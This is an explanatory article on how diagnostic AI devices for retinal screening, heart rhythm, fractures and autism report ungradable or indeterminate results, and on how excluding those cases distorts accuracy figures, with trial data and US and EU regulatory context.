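# How medical diagnostic AI handles indeterminate results and refers cases to clinicians

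## What a diagnostic AI can say besides yes and no

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image, a tissue slide or a recording and reports whether it shows signs of disease. The output is usually positive or negative, but many systems can also return a non-answer, which is neither. The photograph may have been too blurred to analyse, the score may have fallen too close to the threshold between positive and negative, or the developers may have decided in advance that a clinician should handle that kind of case. A patient who receives a non-answer still needs a diagnosis. Non-answers also affect how accuracy figures should be read, since researchers can leave the unanswered cases out. General-purpose language and vision-language models, which were not built for one diagnostic task, can also decline to answer, and the people who score them have to decide whether to give any credit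 for declining.

A 60-year-old man with diabetes is at his family doctor's practice. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before he notices any change in his sight. A nurse takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to software on a remote server, which returns a message that their quality is insufficient. The nurse widens his pupils with eye drops, tries again and gets the same message. Nobody at the practice is trained to read retinal photographs. What should the software report now, and who should act on it?

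The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to settle both questions in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a system for this kind of eye screening. The FDA's decision summary, available as a transcript from Innolitics, directs staff to immediately retest or refer any patient who gets no result. It also warns that a patient like this man, for whom the software still returns nothing after the drops, may have sight-threatening retinal disease or another abnormality such as a cataract. A cataract clouds the lens, which can spoil both the photograph and the patient's vision. He should leave with an appointment to see an eye specialist, and his doctor should treat the failed test as a reason for concern.

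### Accuracy when some patients get no answer

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way to tell whether a patient has the disease. For retinal software, this can be a panel of trained graders who read more detailed photographs. The invented counts below describe 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease according to the reference standard, so the prevalence (the share of the group with the disease) is 10%.

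| Device output | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| Negative | 8 | 760 | 768 |
| No answer | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) defines sensitivity as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity as the probability that a person without it tests negative. Among the patients who got a positive or negative result, 80 had the disease and 800 did not. The device flagged 72 of the 80, a sensitivity of 90%, and cleared 760 of the 800, a specificity of 95%.

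A doctor who has a result needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, here 72 of 112, or 64%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, here 760 of 768, or 99%. Both depend on prevalence, even if the device's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the device moved to a clinic where only 1 in 100 of the patients given a yes or no had the disease, it would correctly flag 90 out of 10,000 such patients and wrongly flag 495. The positive predictive value would drop to 15%.

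All of these percentages leave out the 120 patients in the third row. The device gave a positive or negative result to 880 of 1,000 patients, an answer rate of 88%, and its sensitivity and specificity describe only those 880. A device could score perfectly among answered cases by answering only the easiest case in a thousand, or reach an answer rate of 100% by calling every patient negative.

Other names for the answer rate include determinate rate, imageability, diagnosability and coverage. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues call it "test yield" in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, and they show how much it can matter using a study of CT urography (a scan of the urinary tract) as a test for bladder cancer. About 15% of the scans were technically sound but inconclusive. The scan was right 99% of the time when these were excluded, but only 84% of the time when they were counted among the valid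 results. The study did not involve AI, but the same arithmetic applies to diagnostic AI.

Patients who get no answer may also differ from the rest. In the invented table, 20 of these 120 patients have the disease, or 17%, against 9% of those who got an answer. This difference can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of a result among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. Here 20% of the diseased patients got no answer and 11% of the others did, a ratio of 1.8. A ratio of 1 would have left the doctor's estimate at its initial 10%, while this one raises it to 17%. Leaving out the unanswered patients also makes the device look more accurate than it is, since only 72 of the 100 people with the disease received a positive result. One way to correct this is an intention-to-diagnose analysis, which keeps every tested patient in the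 calculation.

### Why the device gave no answer

A single likelihood ratio for all non-answers averages over quite different events. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which gives guidance on the STARD checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, puts the frequency of such results at up to 40% for some tests and recommends reporting the reasons. It uses "indeterminate" for any result that is neither positive nor negative, while Shinkins and colleagues follow an older scheme that keeps the word for results with a likelihood ratio of about 1. For AI, it is more practical to call a result indeterminate when the software analysed the input but the score fell between the limit for a negative result and the limit for a positive one.

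Such a score must be kept apart from an ungradable input, an image or recording too poor or incomplete to analyse, because the clinician should respond to each differently. Shinkins and colleagues class an uninterpretable result as invalid, and if the cause is unrelated to the disease, staff can often repeat the test. EyeArt, another retinal system, follows this principle. According to the clearance file from FDA (2023), it reports each eye as negative, positive or ungradable, gives the operator feedback on image quality during the session, and allows a second attempt after the pupils have widened. If the second attempt also fails, the cause may lie in the patient. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which the weight of the aortic valve, which rises as calcium builds up in it, was related to whether doctors could interpret the image.

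Repeating the test does little to resolve an indeterminate score, because the image was already good and a new one will produce the same score, apart from measurement error or a change in the patient. Such scores lie where the values for healthy and diseased people overlap, and developers set the width of the indeterminate band by weighing missed disease against false alarms. The clinician learns that this test cannot determine whether the patient has the disease and that the patient needs a different test, a human reading or a later visit. Some of these patients may be developing the disease. Stahlmann and colleagues point out that a study that excludes them keeps mainly the clear-cut cases, and so can overstate accuracy for the people who will actually take the test.

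A case can also fall outside the device's intended use. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and for one model of camera. The device's accuracy may not have been established for a child's eye or another camera, even if the photograph is sharp. If the software rejects such a photograph, the clinician learns only that this was the wrong test, and nothing about the patient's health. The software may also fail to reject it, which is often the harder problem. The US rule for retinal diagnostic software, in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a warning against screening for conditions beyond the indicated uses, but does not expressly require the software to recognise an unsuitable patient. Even a valid negative result is limited, because IDx-DR does not look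 for glaucoma, so clearing a patient of retinopathy does not rule out glaucoma.

Technical failure is the least informative kind of indeterminate result. Both retinal systems send images over the internet to a remote server, and a lost connection reveals nothing about the eye. In the bladder cancer study, technical failures spoiled five of 747 scans. The investigators checked that these failures were unrelated to the disease, excluded the scans from the accuracy figures, and still reported how many there were and why. That check is worth making each time, because some failures labelled "technical" may be related to the disease. EQUATOR Network's guidance groups technical faults with insufficient samples, such as a tumour needle biopsy that collects no cells, which may result from the nature of the tumour or from how the clinician took the sample.

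Unlike these other results, a planned referral occurs when everything is working as intended. A hospital can set software to issue a report only when an image looks clearly normal and to pass every other image to a clinician. The software then has one limit instead of two, and no positive output. An obvious tumour, a doubtful shadow and a blurred film all reach the radiologist as referrals. Unless the software attaches its score or its reason, the radiologist knows only that the image did not meet a strict standard for normality. If most patients are healthy and the standard is very strict, most of those referred may be healthy.

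### Who acts on a non-answer

The harm a non-answer can do depends on whether anyone else is looking at the image. US radiology rules in the eCFR distinguish software that assists a reader from software that reorders the worklist. An assisting device marks or describes suspicious areas, but the clinician still reads the whole image and makes the decision. If the device returns nothing, the patient still gets the reading they would have had without it. The remaining risk is that a radiologist may see no marks and assume the image is clear when the software never analysed it.

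Triage software alerts clinicians to scans that look urgent. Under the federal rule, it does not remove any case from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for all of them. A scan that the software could not process therefore still gets read, but it may be read later than in a hospital without the software, because flagged scans have moved ahead of it. A planned referral system that issues final reports on normal images takes those images out of the queue, so it cannot count as triage software under the rule. The labels of both assisting and triage devices must describe situations in which the device may fail, and the rule gives poor image quality as an example.

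An autonomous device is one whose result people act on without a clinician reading the same image. The device used for the man with diabetes is autonomous. If it can't give a yes or no, no clinician is reading his photograph either, so he may go home with no follow-up arranged unless the practice has already decided who will retake the photograph or book the specialist.

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI somewhat differently. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US procedure codes, sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The framework dates from 2022, and revisions described in the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* clarified the definitions but kept the structure. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* further divides autonomous AI by what a clinician must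 do. At Level I, the system offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a clinician must act to carry it out. At Level II, it starts the process itself but alerts a clinician, who can override it. At Level III, it starts managing the patient, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. Each level presupposes that the system has reached a conclusion. When it hasn't, even a Level III system needs a separate instruction to hand the patient to a named person.

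### How devices reach the market

Most moderate-risk devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, as NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) explains. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, be as safe and effective, and have no technological differences that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

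A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA judges it on its own evidence, and a successful request creates a new category of device with its own rules. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the device can then serve as a predicate for others, and the agency publishes a summary of its decision. IDx-DR came to market this way, and EyeArt now falls under the category IDx-DR created.

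The way the first device in a category handles unreadable images can shape how later ones handle them. When EyeArt's manufacturer sought clearance for version 2.2.0, it listed negative, positive and "ungradable" as outputs of both the new version and the previous one, and described the two sets as equivalent. The rule for the category requires manufacturers to evaluate sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values across the range of available outputs, but it does not set a minimum for how often a device must give a positive or negative result.

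In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. No central agency approves the device. For devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) first examines the manufacturer's technical and clinical evidence. A companion regulation covers tests on samples taken from the body, and these can include software that analyses pathology slides.

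The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found none that used generative AI or ran on a large language model.

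## Images the device cannot read

Retinal screening has the fullest record of how often diagnostic software cannot read a photograph. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three FDA-cleared systems: EyeArt, AEYE-DS and LumineticsCore. LumineticsCore is the current name of IDx-DR (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023, *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), but most studies use the older name. In the trials behind their clearances, each system gave a result for more than 95% of the patients or eyes counted. At a German hospital that used IDx-DR without eye drops, a third of the patients got no result.

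### From the camera to a result

IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which handles sharp central vision. Before any diagnosis, an image-quality algorithm checks all four. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm as a set of independent detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the photograph covers the right area of retina. Within seconds it reports whether the quality is sufficient and, if not, whether the fault lies in the field of view or in the image itself, so the operator knows whether to re-aim the camera or try for a sharper picture.

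The diagnostic algorithm runs only after all four photographs have passed. It searches for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into one output for the patient: "more than mild" retinopathy detected or not detected. People below that level need a yearly check, and those above it should see a specialist who can consider treatment.

In the trial that supported authorisation, the operator could submit photographs three times. If all three attempts failed, the patient received drops to widen the pupils. The operator waited until the pupils measured at least 5 mm or half an hour had passed, and could then try three more times. If all six attempts failed, the final output was "insufficient quality".

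Under the label reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, patients without a result "should always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". Retesting makes sense after one hurried attempt through a narrow pupil, but it is unlikely to help a patient who has already had all six attempts. A later version of the software makes it easier to see when to stop. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, it marks each photograph with a green tick or a red cross and, after repeated failed attempts, indicates that the exam is complete.

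### What the trial counted

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Of the 892 patients who completed every procedure, 40 had reference photographs that the specialist reading centre could not grade. IDx-DR gave no usable result for another 33, which left 819 for the accuracy figures. Imageability was 96.1%, or 819 of the 852 patients with gradable reference photographs. This figure excludes the 40 patients without a reference grading, some of whom probably had eyes that are hard for any camera to photograph.

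Operators succeeded at the first attempt with 64.7% of patients, at the second with 8.5% and at the third with 3.2%. They succeeded with another 19.7% at the fourth attempt, which under the protocol was the first after dilation, and 3.9% needed further attempts. In total, 23.6% of patients needed drops. Operators therefore succeeded with about 12% of patients by retaking the photographs through undilated pupils, and with twice as many by using dilation.

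The share of patients whose images the device can read also depends on where the developers set the quality limit. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, the manufacturer replaced the image-quality algorithm and ran the new one on stored photographs from 850 of the trial's patients. The original software could read the first, undilated submission for 62.7% of patients and the last submission for 96.4%. With the new algorithm, these figures were 64.9% and 95.2%. The number of patients who got no result from their final photographs rose from 31 to 41. Among patients who did get a result, sensitivity and specificity each rose by less than one percentage point.

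The proportion of patients with unreadable images who had the disease is less certain. The FDA's summary of the original trial reports 10 of 38, or 26%, close to the 24% among patients with a result. But elsewhere the same summary gives the number of patients without a result as 33, and Abràmoff and colleagues report 10 of 33, or 30%. The figures for version 2.3 imply 5 of 31, or 16%, for the original software. These samples are too small to show whether patients with unreadable images are more likely to have the disease than the rest, since 10 of 38 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 42%. They do show that a clinic cannot assume a patient whose result is "insufficient quality" is probably negative.

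### Comparing imageability between devices

EyeArt's manufacturer tested it on 655 patients at primary care and ophthalmology sites, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt*. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* describes a trial of that device on 531 patients in the United States and Israel, with inexperienced operators and up to six attempts. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the IDx-DR software for a cheaper handheld camera on 626 patients.

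| Device | Counted per | Final imageability | Result without eye drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Patient | 96.1% | 76.4% |
| Handheld version of IDx-DR | Patient | 95.8% | – |
| Handheld version of IDx-DR | Eye | 90.6% | 84.5% |
| EyeArt | Eye | 96.5–98.6% | 81.7–94.2% (first attempt only) |
| AEYE-DS | Patient | 99.1% | 88% |

These figures can't be used to rank the devices, because the trials counted successes differently. EyeArt reports on each eye separately, so a patient with one cloudy eye still contributes one success. The original IDx-DR needs good photographs of both eyes, so the same patient would count as a complete failure. The handheld version had a higher success rate per patient than per eye, apparently because one readable eye could be enough for a result.

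Imageability rates also leave out some of the eyes that are hardest to grade. At ophthalmology sites that enrolled patients in sequence, EyeArt returned "ungradable" for 8 of 380 eyes. The reading centre could not grade three of those eyes either, and the imageability of 98.6% excludes them. AEYE-DS's imageability of 99.1% corresponds to only about four failures, yet its accuracy figures cover 462 of the 531 people enrolled. Most of the other 69 must have been excluded for some reason other than rejection by the software.

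AEYE-DS may still be better at reading difficult photographs. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), a team that includes AEYE Health staff, report imageability of about 99% in three trials, two of them with a handheld camera, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. They stress that the system needs only one photograph per eye and can use images of mediocre quality. Tolerance for poor images probably matters more than the number of photographs, since the FDA summary gives 99.1% for both one and two photographs per eye. The accuracy figures give no sign that the system achieves this by guessing on bad images. Sensitivity was 93%, against 87% for IDx-DR, although only 57 patients in the AEYE-DS analysis had the disease and the confidence interval is 83% to 97%.

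### Routine use at a German hospital

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,716 patients at a diabetes and heart hospital in Karlsburg, north-eastern Germany, between February 2020 and December 2023. Staff took the photographs without pupil-dilating drops. They could not get any photograph of 98 patients and got an incomplete set for 35, so 7.8% lacked the images that IDx-DR requires. The software rejected the photographs of another 438 patients (25.5%) and gave a result for the remaining 1,145 (66.7%).

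Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, found much the same among 875 patients. Staff could not get images of 10.5%, IDx-DR could not analyse the images of another 26.1%, and 63.4% received a result. This is very unlikely to be independent confirmation, because the patients were inpatients at the same Karlsburg hospital between February 2020 and November 2021, inside the period of the larger study, and the two papers share ten authors. Neither paper gives the number of patients who appear in both. If the smaller group lies almost entirely within the larger one, about 25% of the larger study's remaining patients had unreadable photographs and about 5% lacked a full set. Staff would then have become better at obtaining photographs, while the share of patients whose photographs the software could not read would have changed little.

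Most of the gap between the answer rates of 96% in the trial and 67% in Karlsburg disappears when Karlsburg is compared with the trial's first attempt. Before any retakes or pupil-dilating drops, IDx-DR could read the photographs of 62.7% of trial patients. In the larger Karlsburg study, it could read 72% of the complete sets of photographs. Hunfeld and colleagues did not let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic. They acknowledge that retakes would have raised the answer rate.

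Other studies also suggest that dilation makes photographs easier to read. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors read handheld photographs of the same 700 patients before and after dilating drops. The share of patients with at least one eye that either doctor could not grade fell from 31.0% to 11.4%. Costa, Restrepo and colleagues report in *Impact of mydriasis on image gradability* that 82.1% of handheld images from Brazil were gradable with dilation and 55.6% without, though they compared separate groups of images. In Karlsburg, Hunfeld and colleagues measured the pupils of 141 patients. The average pupil diameter was 4.3 mm in patients who received a result, 3.5 mm in those with unreadable photographs and 2.7 mm in those without a full set of photographs. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a result.

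Staff had a reason to avoid pupil-widening drops. In a few people, the drops can trigger acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, and Karlsburg has an ophthalmologist on site only once a week. The risk is small; Hunfeld and colleagues cite the Rotterdam study, in which it happened to two of 6,760 participants. A clinic that never uses drops avoids this risk but has to send many more patients to a specialist without a result.

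The operator also made a difference. One nurse failed to get images of 15.8% of 474 patients, and another of only 3.3% of 212. A medical student got a full set from all 86 patients. IDx-DR could not read 46.9% of the student's sets on the first day, but it could read all of them by the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the unreadable share rose to 18.8%. These daily figures rest on few patients, and the nurses may have seen different kinds of people. The trial's operators were beginners too, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation, although they had certified that they had successfully photographed ten people before the trial began. The camera may also have mattered. Staff using a Zeiss camera failed to get images of 40% of 47 patients. The US authorisation covers only one Topcon model.

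Cataract had a stronger association with unreadable photographs than any other factor Hunfeld and colleagues examined. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of about 60% of patients whose records noted that a cataract impaired the view of the retina, although there were only about 20 such patients for each eye. Patients with unreadable photographs were also older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who received a result. The study analysed one factor at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of age from those of cataracts and small pupils, which are both more common in older people.

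The hospital also accepted patients whom the trial would have excluded for known severe retinopathy, earlier laser treatment of the retina or persistent visual symptoms. In Karlsburg, staff could not get a full set of images from 34% of the 97 patients with past laser treatment in the left eye. Age differences should have made imaging easier in Karlsburg, since patients in the larger Karlsburg study had a mean age of 50, while the trial's patients had a median age of 59.

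Routine screening without pupil-dilating drops can achieve a much higher rate of results than Karlsburg's. In *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system*, Gil, Arad and colleagues (2026) used AEYE-DS in an endocrinology clinic, with a novice operator and a newer Topcon camera. They obtained results for 245 of 256 adults (95.7%) without dilating any pupils. The clinic invited only people with no reported retinopathy, which probably raised the rate. Eyewire's *AEYE Health Partners With Topcon Healthcare* reported a company announcement that gave a slightly higher figure, 100%, for the same camera. Because the software, camera and patients all differed from those in Karlsburg, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to AEYE-DS. Measuring that would require a trial in which both systems analyse photographs of the same people.

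### Why the unreadable patients are not a random sample

Lens data from the IDx-DR trial suggest that photographs do not fail by chance, so leaving out the affected patients could distort a study as well as shrink it. Of the 73 patients whom the investigators could not fully analyse, 47.9% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10.4% of the 819 whom they could. The 73 include the 40 whom the reading centre failed to grade, so the difference describes hard-to-photograph eyes in general, not only those IDx-DR rejected.

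The same 73 patients were more often 65 or older (48% against 31%) and more often Black (47% against 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in mean age or race, but both gaps are larger than chance would easily produce. In the 2024 trial of the handheld version, the patients without an analysable result were again older, by six years on average. A system that fails more often in one group sends more of that group to a second appointment, even if it is equally accurate across groups when it gives a result.

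Retaking photographs cannot eliminate all unreadable images, because part of the difficulty lies in the eye itself. To check consistency, the manufacturer of IDx-DR had ten sets of photographs taken of each of 24 people. Five of the 240 sets were unreadable, and all five came from the same person.

The trial had too few patients with unreadable images to show whether retinopathy was more common among them, but the larger Karlsburg study had enough. Ophthalmologists in that study examined everyone through dilated pupils, including patients without photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues report sensitivities with and without the patients who had no IDx-DR result, which makes it possible to calculate how many patients in each group had retinopathy. More than mild retinopathy was present in 130 of the 571 patients without a result (23%), compared with 183 of the 1,145 with one (16%). The patients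 without a result included 56 of the 134 with severe retinopathy.

Part of that excess may reflect age and long-standing diabetes, which make photography harder and retinopathy more likely. Costa and colleagues found that, without pupil dilation, fewer images were gradable among older patients and those who had had diabetes for longer. A similar excess appears in other eye conditions. *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data* compared good and poor images from two eye centres. At one of them, 24.6% of the poor images showed fatty deposits or related changes in the retina that called for referral, against 7.2% of the good ones.

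### Refusing to answer or giving a score with a warning

IDx-DR withholds its diagnosis when the photographs fail the quality check. RetCAD, a system from the Dutch company Thirona that is available in the European Union, gives each eye a retinopathy score from 0 to 5 and a separate quality score from 0 to 100. If the quality score is below 25, RetCAD marks the image as not analysable and suggests a referral, but still shows the retinopathy score. It accepts one to eight photographs per eye and can assess a patient with only one eye, whereas IDx-DR requires its full set of four photographs.

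Poschkamp and colleagues ran RetCAD on the Karlsburg photographs. It flagged 134 eyes in 120 patients, 7.0% of the cohort, but still scored all of those patients. It scored all 1,618 people who had at least one photograph, while IDx-DR had given results for 473 fewer people.

An ophthalmologist's reading of the same photographs suggests that IDx-DR's quality limit was reasonable. The ophthalmologist could grade the images of 1,217 patients (70.9%), only slightly more than IDx-DR could. RetCAD therefore scored about 400 people whose photographs the ophthalmologist considered unreadable, and it flagged fewer than a third as many. In a sample of 260 eyes, the images that an ophthalmologist rated "uninterpretable" had an average RetCAD quality score of 32, above the cut-off for a warning.

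A score from a poor photograph can still be useful. If the software detects bleeding through a hazy lens, the patient needs an appointment anyway, and the score may help the clinic decide how soon. A low score is much less useful, because the haze may be hiding the damage. A busy clinic may read "no retinopathy" and overlook the warning next to it. IDx-DR prevents that mistake by displaying no diagnosis for such photographs, but it also discards any sign of disease they contain.

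When a device refuses to grade images it cannot read, many more patients are referred. Poschkamp and colleagues modelled a screening programme in which every patient with a positive result or no result would see an ophthalmologist. IDx-DR would have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because they had no result, and missed two people with severe retinopathy. RetCAD at the manufacturer's settings would have sent 369 and missed 13. The RetCAD count includes patients without any photograph but excludes flagged patients with low scores, although the software recommended referring them.

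RetCAD's misses were due to its referral threshold as well as poor photographs. When the researchers lowered the threshold from a score of 2 to just above 0.1, RetCAD missed two people with severe retinopathy, the same number as IDx-DR, and referred 766 people. Even if the clinic had also referred every flagged patient, the total would have stayed below 900. The researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, so it may perform worse at another hospital.

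## Indeterminate results between two thresholds

Even when the input is good enough to analyse, a result can be indeterminate if developers set two thresholds instead of one and the score falls between them. The best thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a referral.

### Setting the thresholds from costs

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. The rule, now known as Chow's reject option, is to reject a case whenever the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from a rejection. Chow treated all errors as equally serious, but the reasoning extends easily to medicine, where missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm.

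Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a referral 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed case 50. These invented losses could measure money or harm, as long as they all use the same scale. A negative result is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is 50p. A positive result is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 5(1 − p). A referral has a loss of 1 whatever the value of p.

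| Probability of disease | Expected cost of a negative result | Expected cost of a positive result | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 1 | Negative |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 25.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Positive |

Referral becomes cheaper than a negative result when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 0.02. It stays cheaper than a positive result as long as 5(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means until p reaches 0.80. With any other costs, the rule is:

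- Call the case negative if p is below the referral cost divided by the cost of a missed case.
- Call it positive if p is above 1 minus the referral cost divided by the cost of a false alarm.
- Refer it if p lies in between.

The band from 0.02 to 0.80 covers most of the scale but may contain few patients. In a screening programme most people are healthy, and good software will give most of them a probability close to zero.

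The band narrows as the cost of referral rises. If a long waiting list doubled that cost to 2, the lower limit would rise to 0.04 and the upper limit would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Above a cost of about 4.5, referral would never be the lowest-cost choice, and a single threshold at 0.09 would separate negative from positive results. The rule also assumes that the clinician diagnoses referred cases correctly. If clinicians make mistakes, developers have to add the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of referral, or use a rule that also models the clinician.

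The two-threshold rule requires calibrated probabilities: about 2% of the patients given a probability of 0.02 should have the disease. Suppose the software gives 0.01 to a group in which 4% have the disease. The rule classifies them all as negative, with an expected loss of 2 per patient, compared with 1 if they were referred.

Unchanged software can become miscalibrated when it moves to a new clinic. Findings that indicate a 2% risk in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease indicate a risk of about 7% in a clinic where 30% have it, if the findings are as common among ill patients, and as common among healthy patients, in both clinics. Some software produces a score that ranks patients without giving a probability. Developers can still set two thresholds on such a score, but they need data from patients with known diagnoses to estimate the risk at each threshold.

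### Middle outputs in heart and fracture software

An indeterminate result can have causes other than a score between two thresholds. Apple's ECG app uses a smartwatch to record the heart's electrical activity and labels each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) or inconclusive. An inconclusive label can result from a heart rate outside the app's range, a different rhythm disorder or too much movement. Apple's main accuracy figures cover only the recordings the app could classify.

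EchoGo Heart Failure, from the British company Ultromics, is closer to Chow's reject option. It checks an ultrasound video for signs of a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of the blood it holds. If its estimate is too uncertain, it gives no classification.

BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, draws boxes around possible fractures on X-rays and labels the less certain ones "doubt". This label works more like a weak positive than a missing result, because it points a clinician who is already reading the image to a particular spot. Researchers can count it as positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or as negative, which does the opposite. Both choices keep every patient in the analysis, but they give different accuracy figures for the same software.

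### How Canvas Dx produces a result

Canvas Dx returns an indeterminate result more often than any other output. The Californian company Cognoa developed it to help clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or clinician. The FDA authorised it in June 2021 through the De Novo route, under the name Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid. The device is not autonomous. According to its label, clinicians should combine the output with the child's history and their own observations.

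The software uses three sets of answers. A parent answers 18 or 21 questions in a phone app, depending on the child's age, and uploads two short home videos. Trained analysts watch the videos and answer 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour. A clinician then answers another 13 or 15 questions. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees. It adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

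According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the model combines all the answers into one number between 1 and 6. A number above the upper threshold gives "Positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), and one below the lower threshold gives "Negative for ASD". Anything in between gives "No Result", which the company later renamed "Indeterminate".

Cognoa based the thresholds on minimum predictive values rather than on stated harms of a wrong result or no result. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, report that the company and the FDA first agreed that positive results had to be right more than 65% of the time and negative results more than 85% of the time. The developers then compared versions of the model that met both minimums but left different shares of children without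 an answer.

This method can give different thresholds from Chow's rule because a predictive value is an average over everyone who gets a particular result, while Chow's rule depends on the risk of a patient right at the threshold. Negative results could be right 98% of the time even if children just below the threshold had a much higher than 2% chance of being autistic.

### The trial

Cognoa tested the device at 14 US sites in 2019 and 2020. Of the 711 children enrolled, 585 had complete device inputs and 425 also had a full specialist assessment. The COVID-19 pandemic closed nine of the sites and prevented about 100 specialist visits. For the reference standard, one specialist examined the child and a second reviewed the child's medical history and a video of the assessment. The two disagreed on 21% of the children, and a third specialist decided those cases.

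The trial had to meet the two minimum predictive values, and the investigators had to measure the share of children who got no result. The FDA summary gives no upper limit for that share, so a device that gave a result for only one child in ten could have met the same goals.

| Device output | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No Result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
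| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The device gave a positive or negative result for 135 of the 425 children (31.8%). The positive predictive value was 81% (95% confidence interval 70% to 89%), and the negative predictive value was 98% (91% to 100%). Sensitivity was 98% and specificity 79% among these 135 children, but both are much lower when the calculation includes all 425.

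Both predictive values were well above the goals, which suggests Cognoa could have moved the thresholds closer together and given results for more children without failing the trial. The company did have an internal standard for unanswered cases. According to Megerian and colleagues, analysts had to pass a test before they could score videos in the trial, with minimum requirements for predictive values and for the share of children left without a result.

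The FDA considered the high rate of non-answers acceptable because a child with no result could go on to standard testing. The agency also counted this as a possible benefit, since the result might prompt an earlier referral. That is plausible if a family doctor would otherwise have waited, but less convincing if the doctor would have referred the child anyway, because the family has then filmed two videos and answered the questions without benefit. The risks listed in the Innolitics transcript include false positives, false negatives and misread results, but not a delay caused by a non-answer.

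### Which children got no result

Megerian and colleagues argue that withholding an answer protects children whose symptoms are complex, noting that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder. The rate was almost the same among children with a result (121 of 135, or 90%), so simply having a disorder does not explain which children got no result.

The kind of disorder mattered more. The device gave no result for 78% of children who had another developmental or behavioural condition but not autism, compared with 48% of autistic children. Some of the other conditions share features with autism. The device gave no result for 26 of the 40 children in whom the specialists found no disorder, so the middle band was not limited to complicated cases.

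A "No Result" made autism somewhat less likely, because it occurred in 48% of the autistic children and 77% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.62. The probability of autism fell from 29% before the test to 20% after a "No Result", which a doctor should not find very reassuring. The device also left 58 of the 122 autistic children in the trial without a diagnosis.

The specialists did not clearly find children without a result harder to diagnose. They were "completely certain" of the diagnosis for 71% of the autistic children the device had correctly flagged and 64% of the autistic children without a result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Indeterminate results seem to reflect the limits of the 64 answers and the device's model at least as much as real ambiguity in the child.

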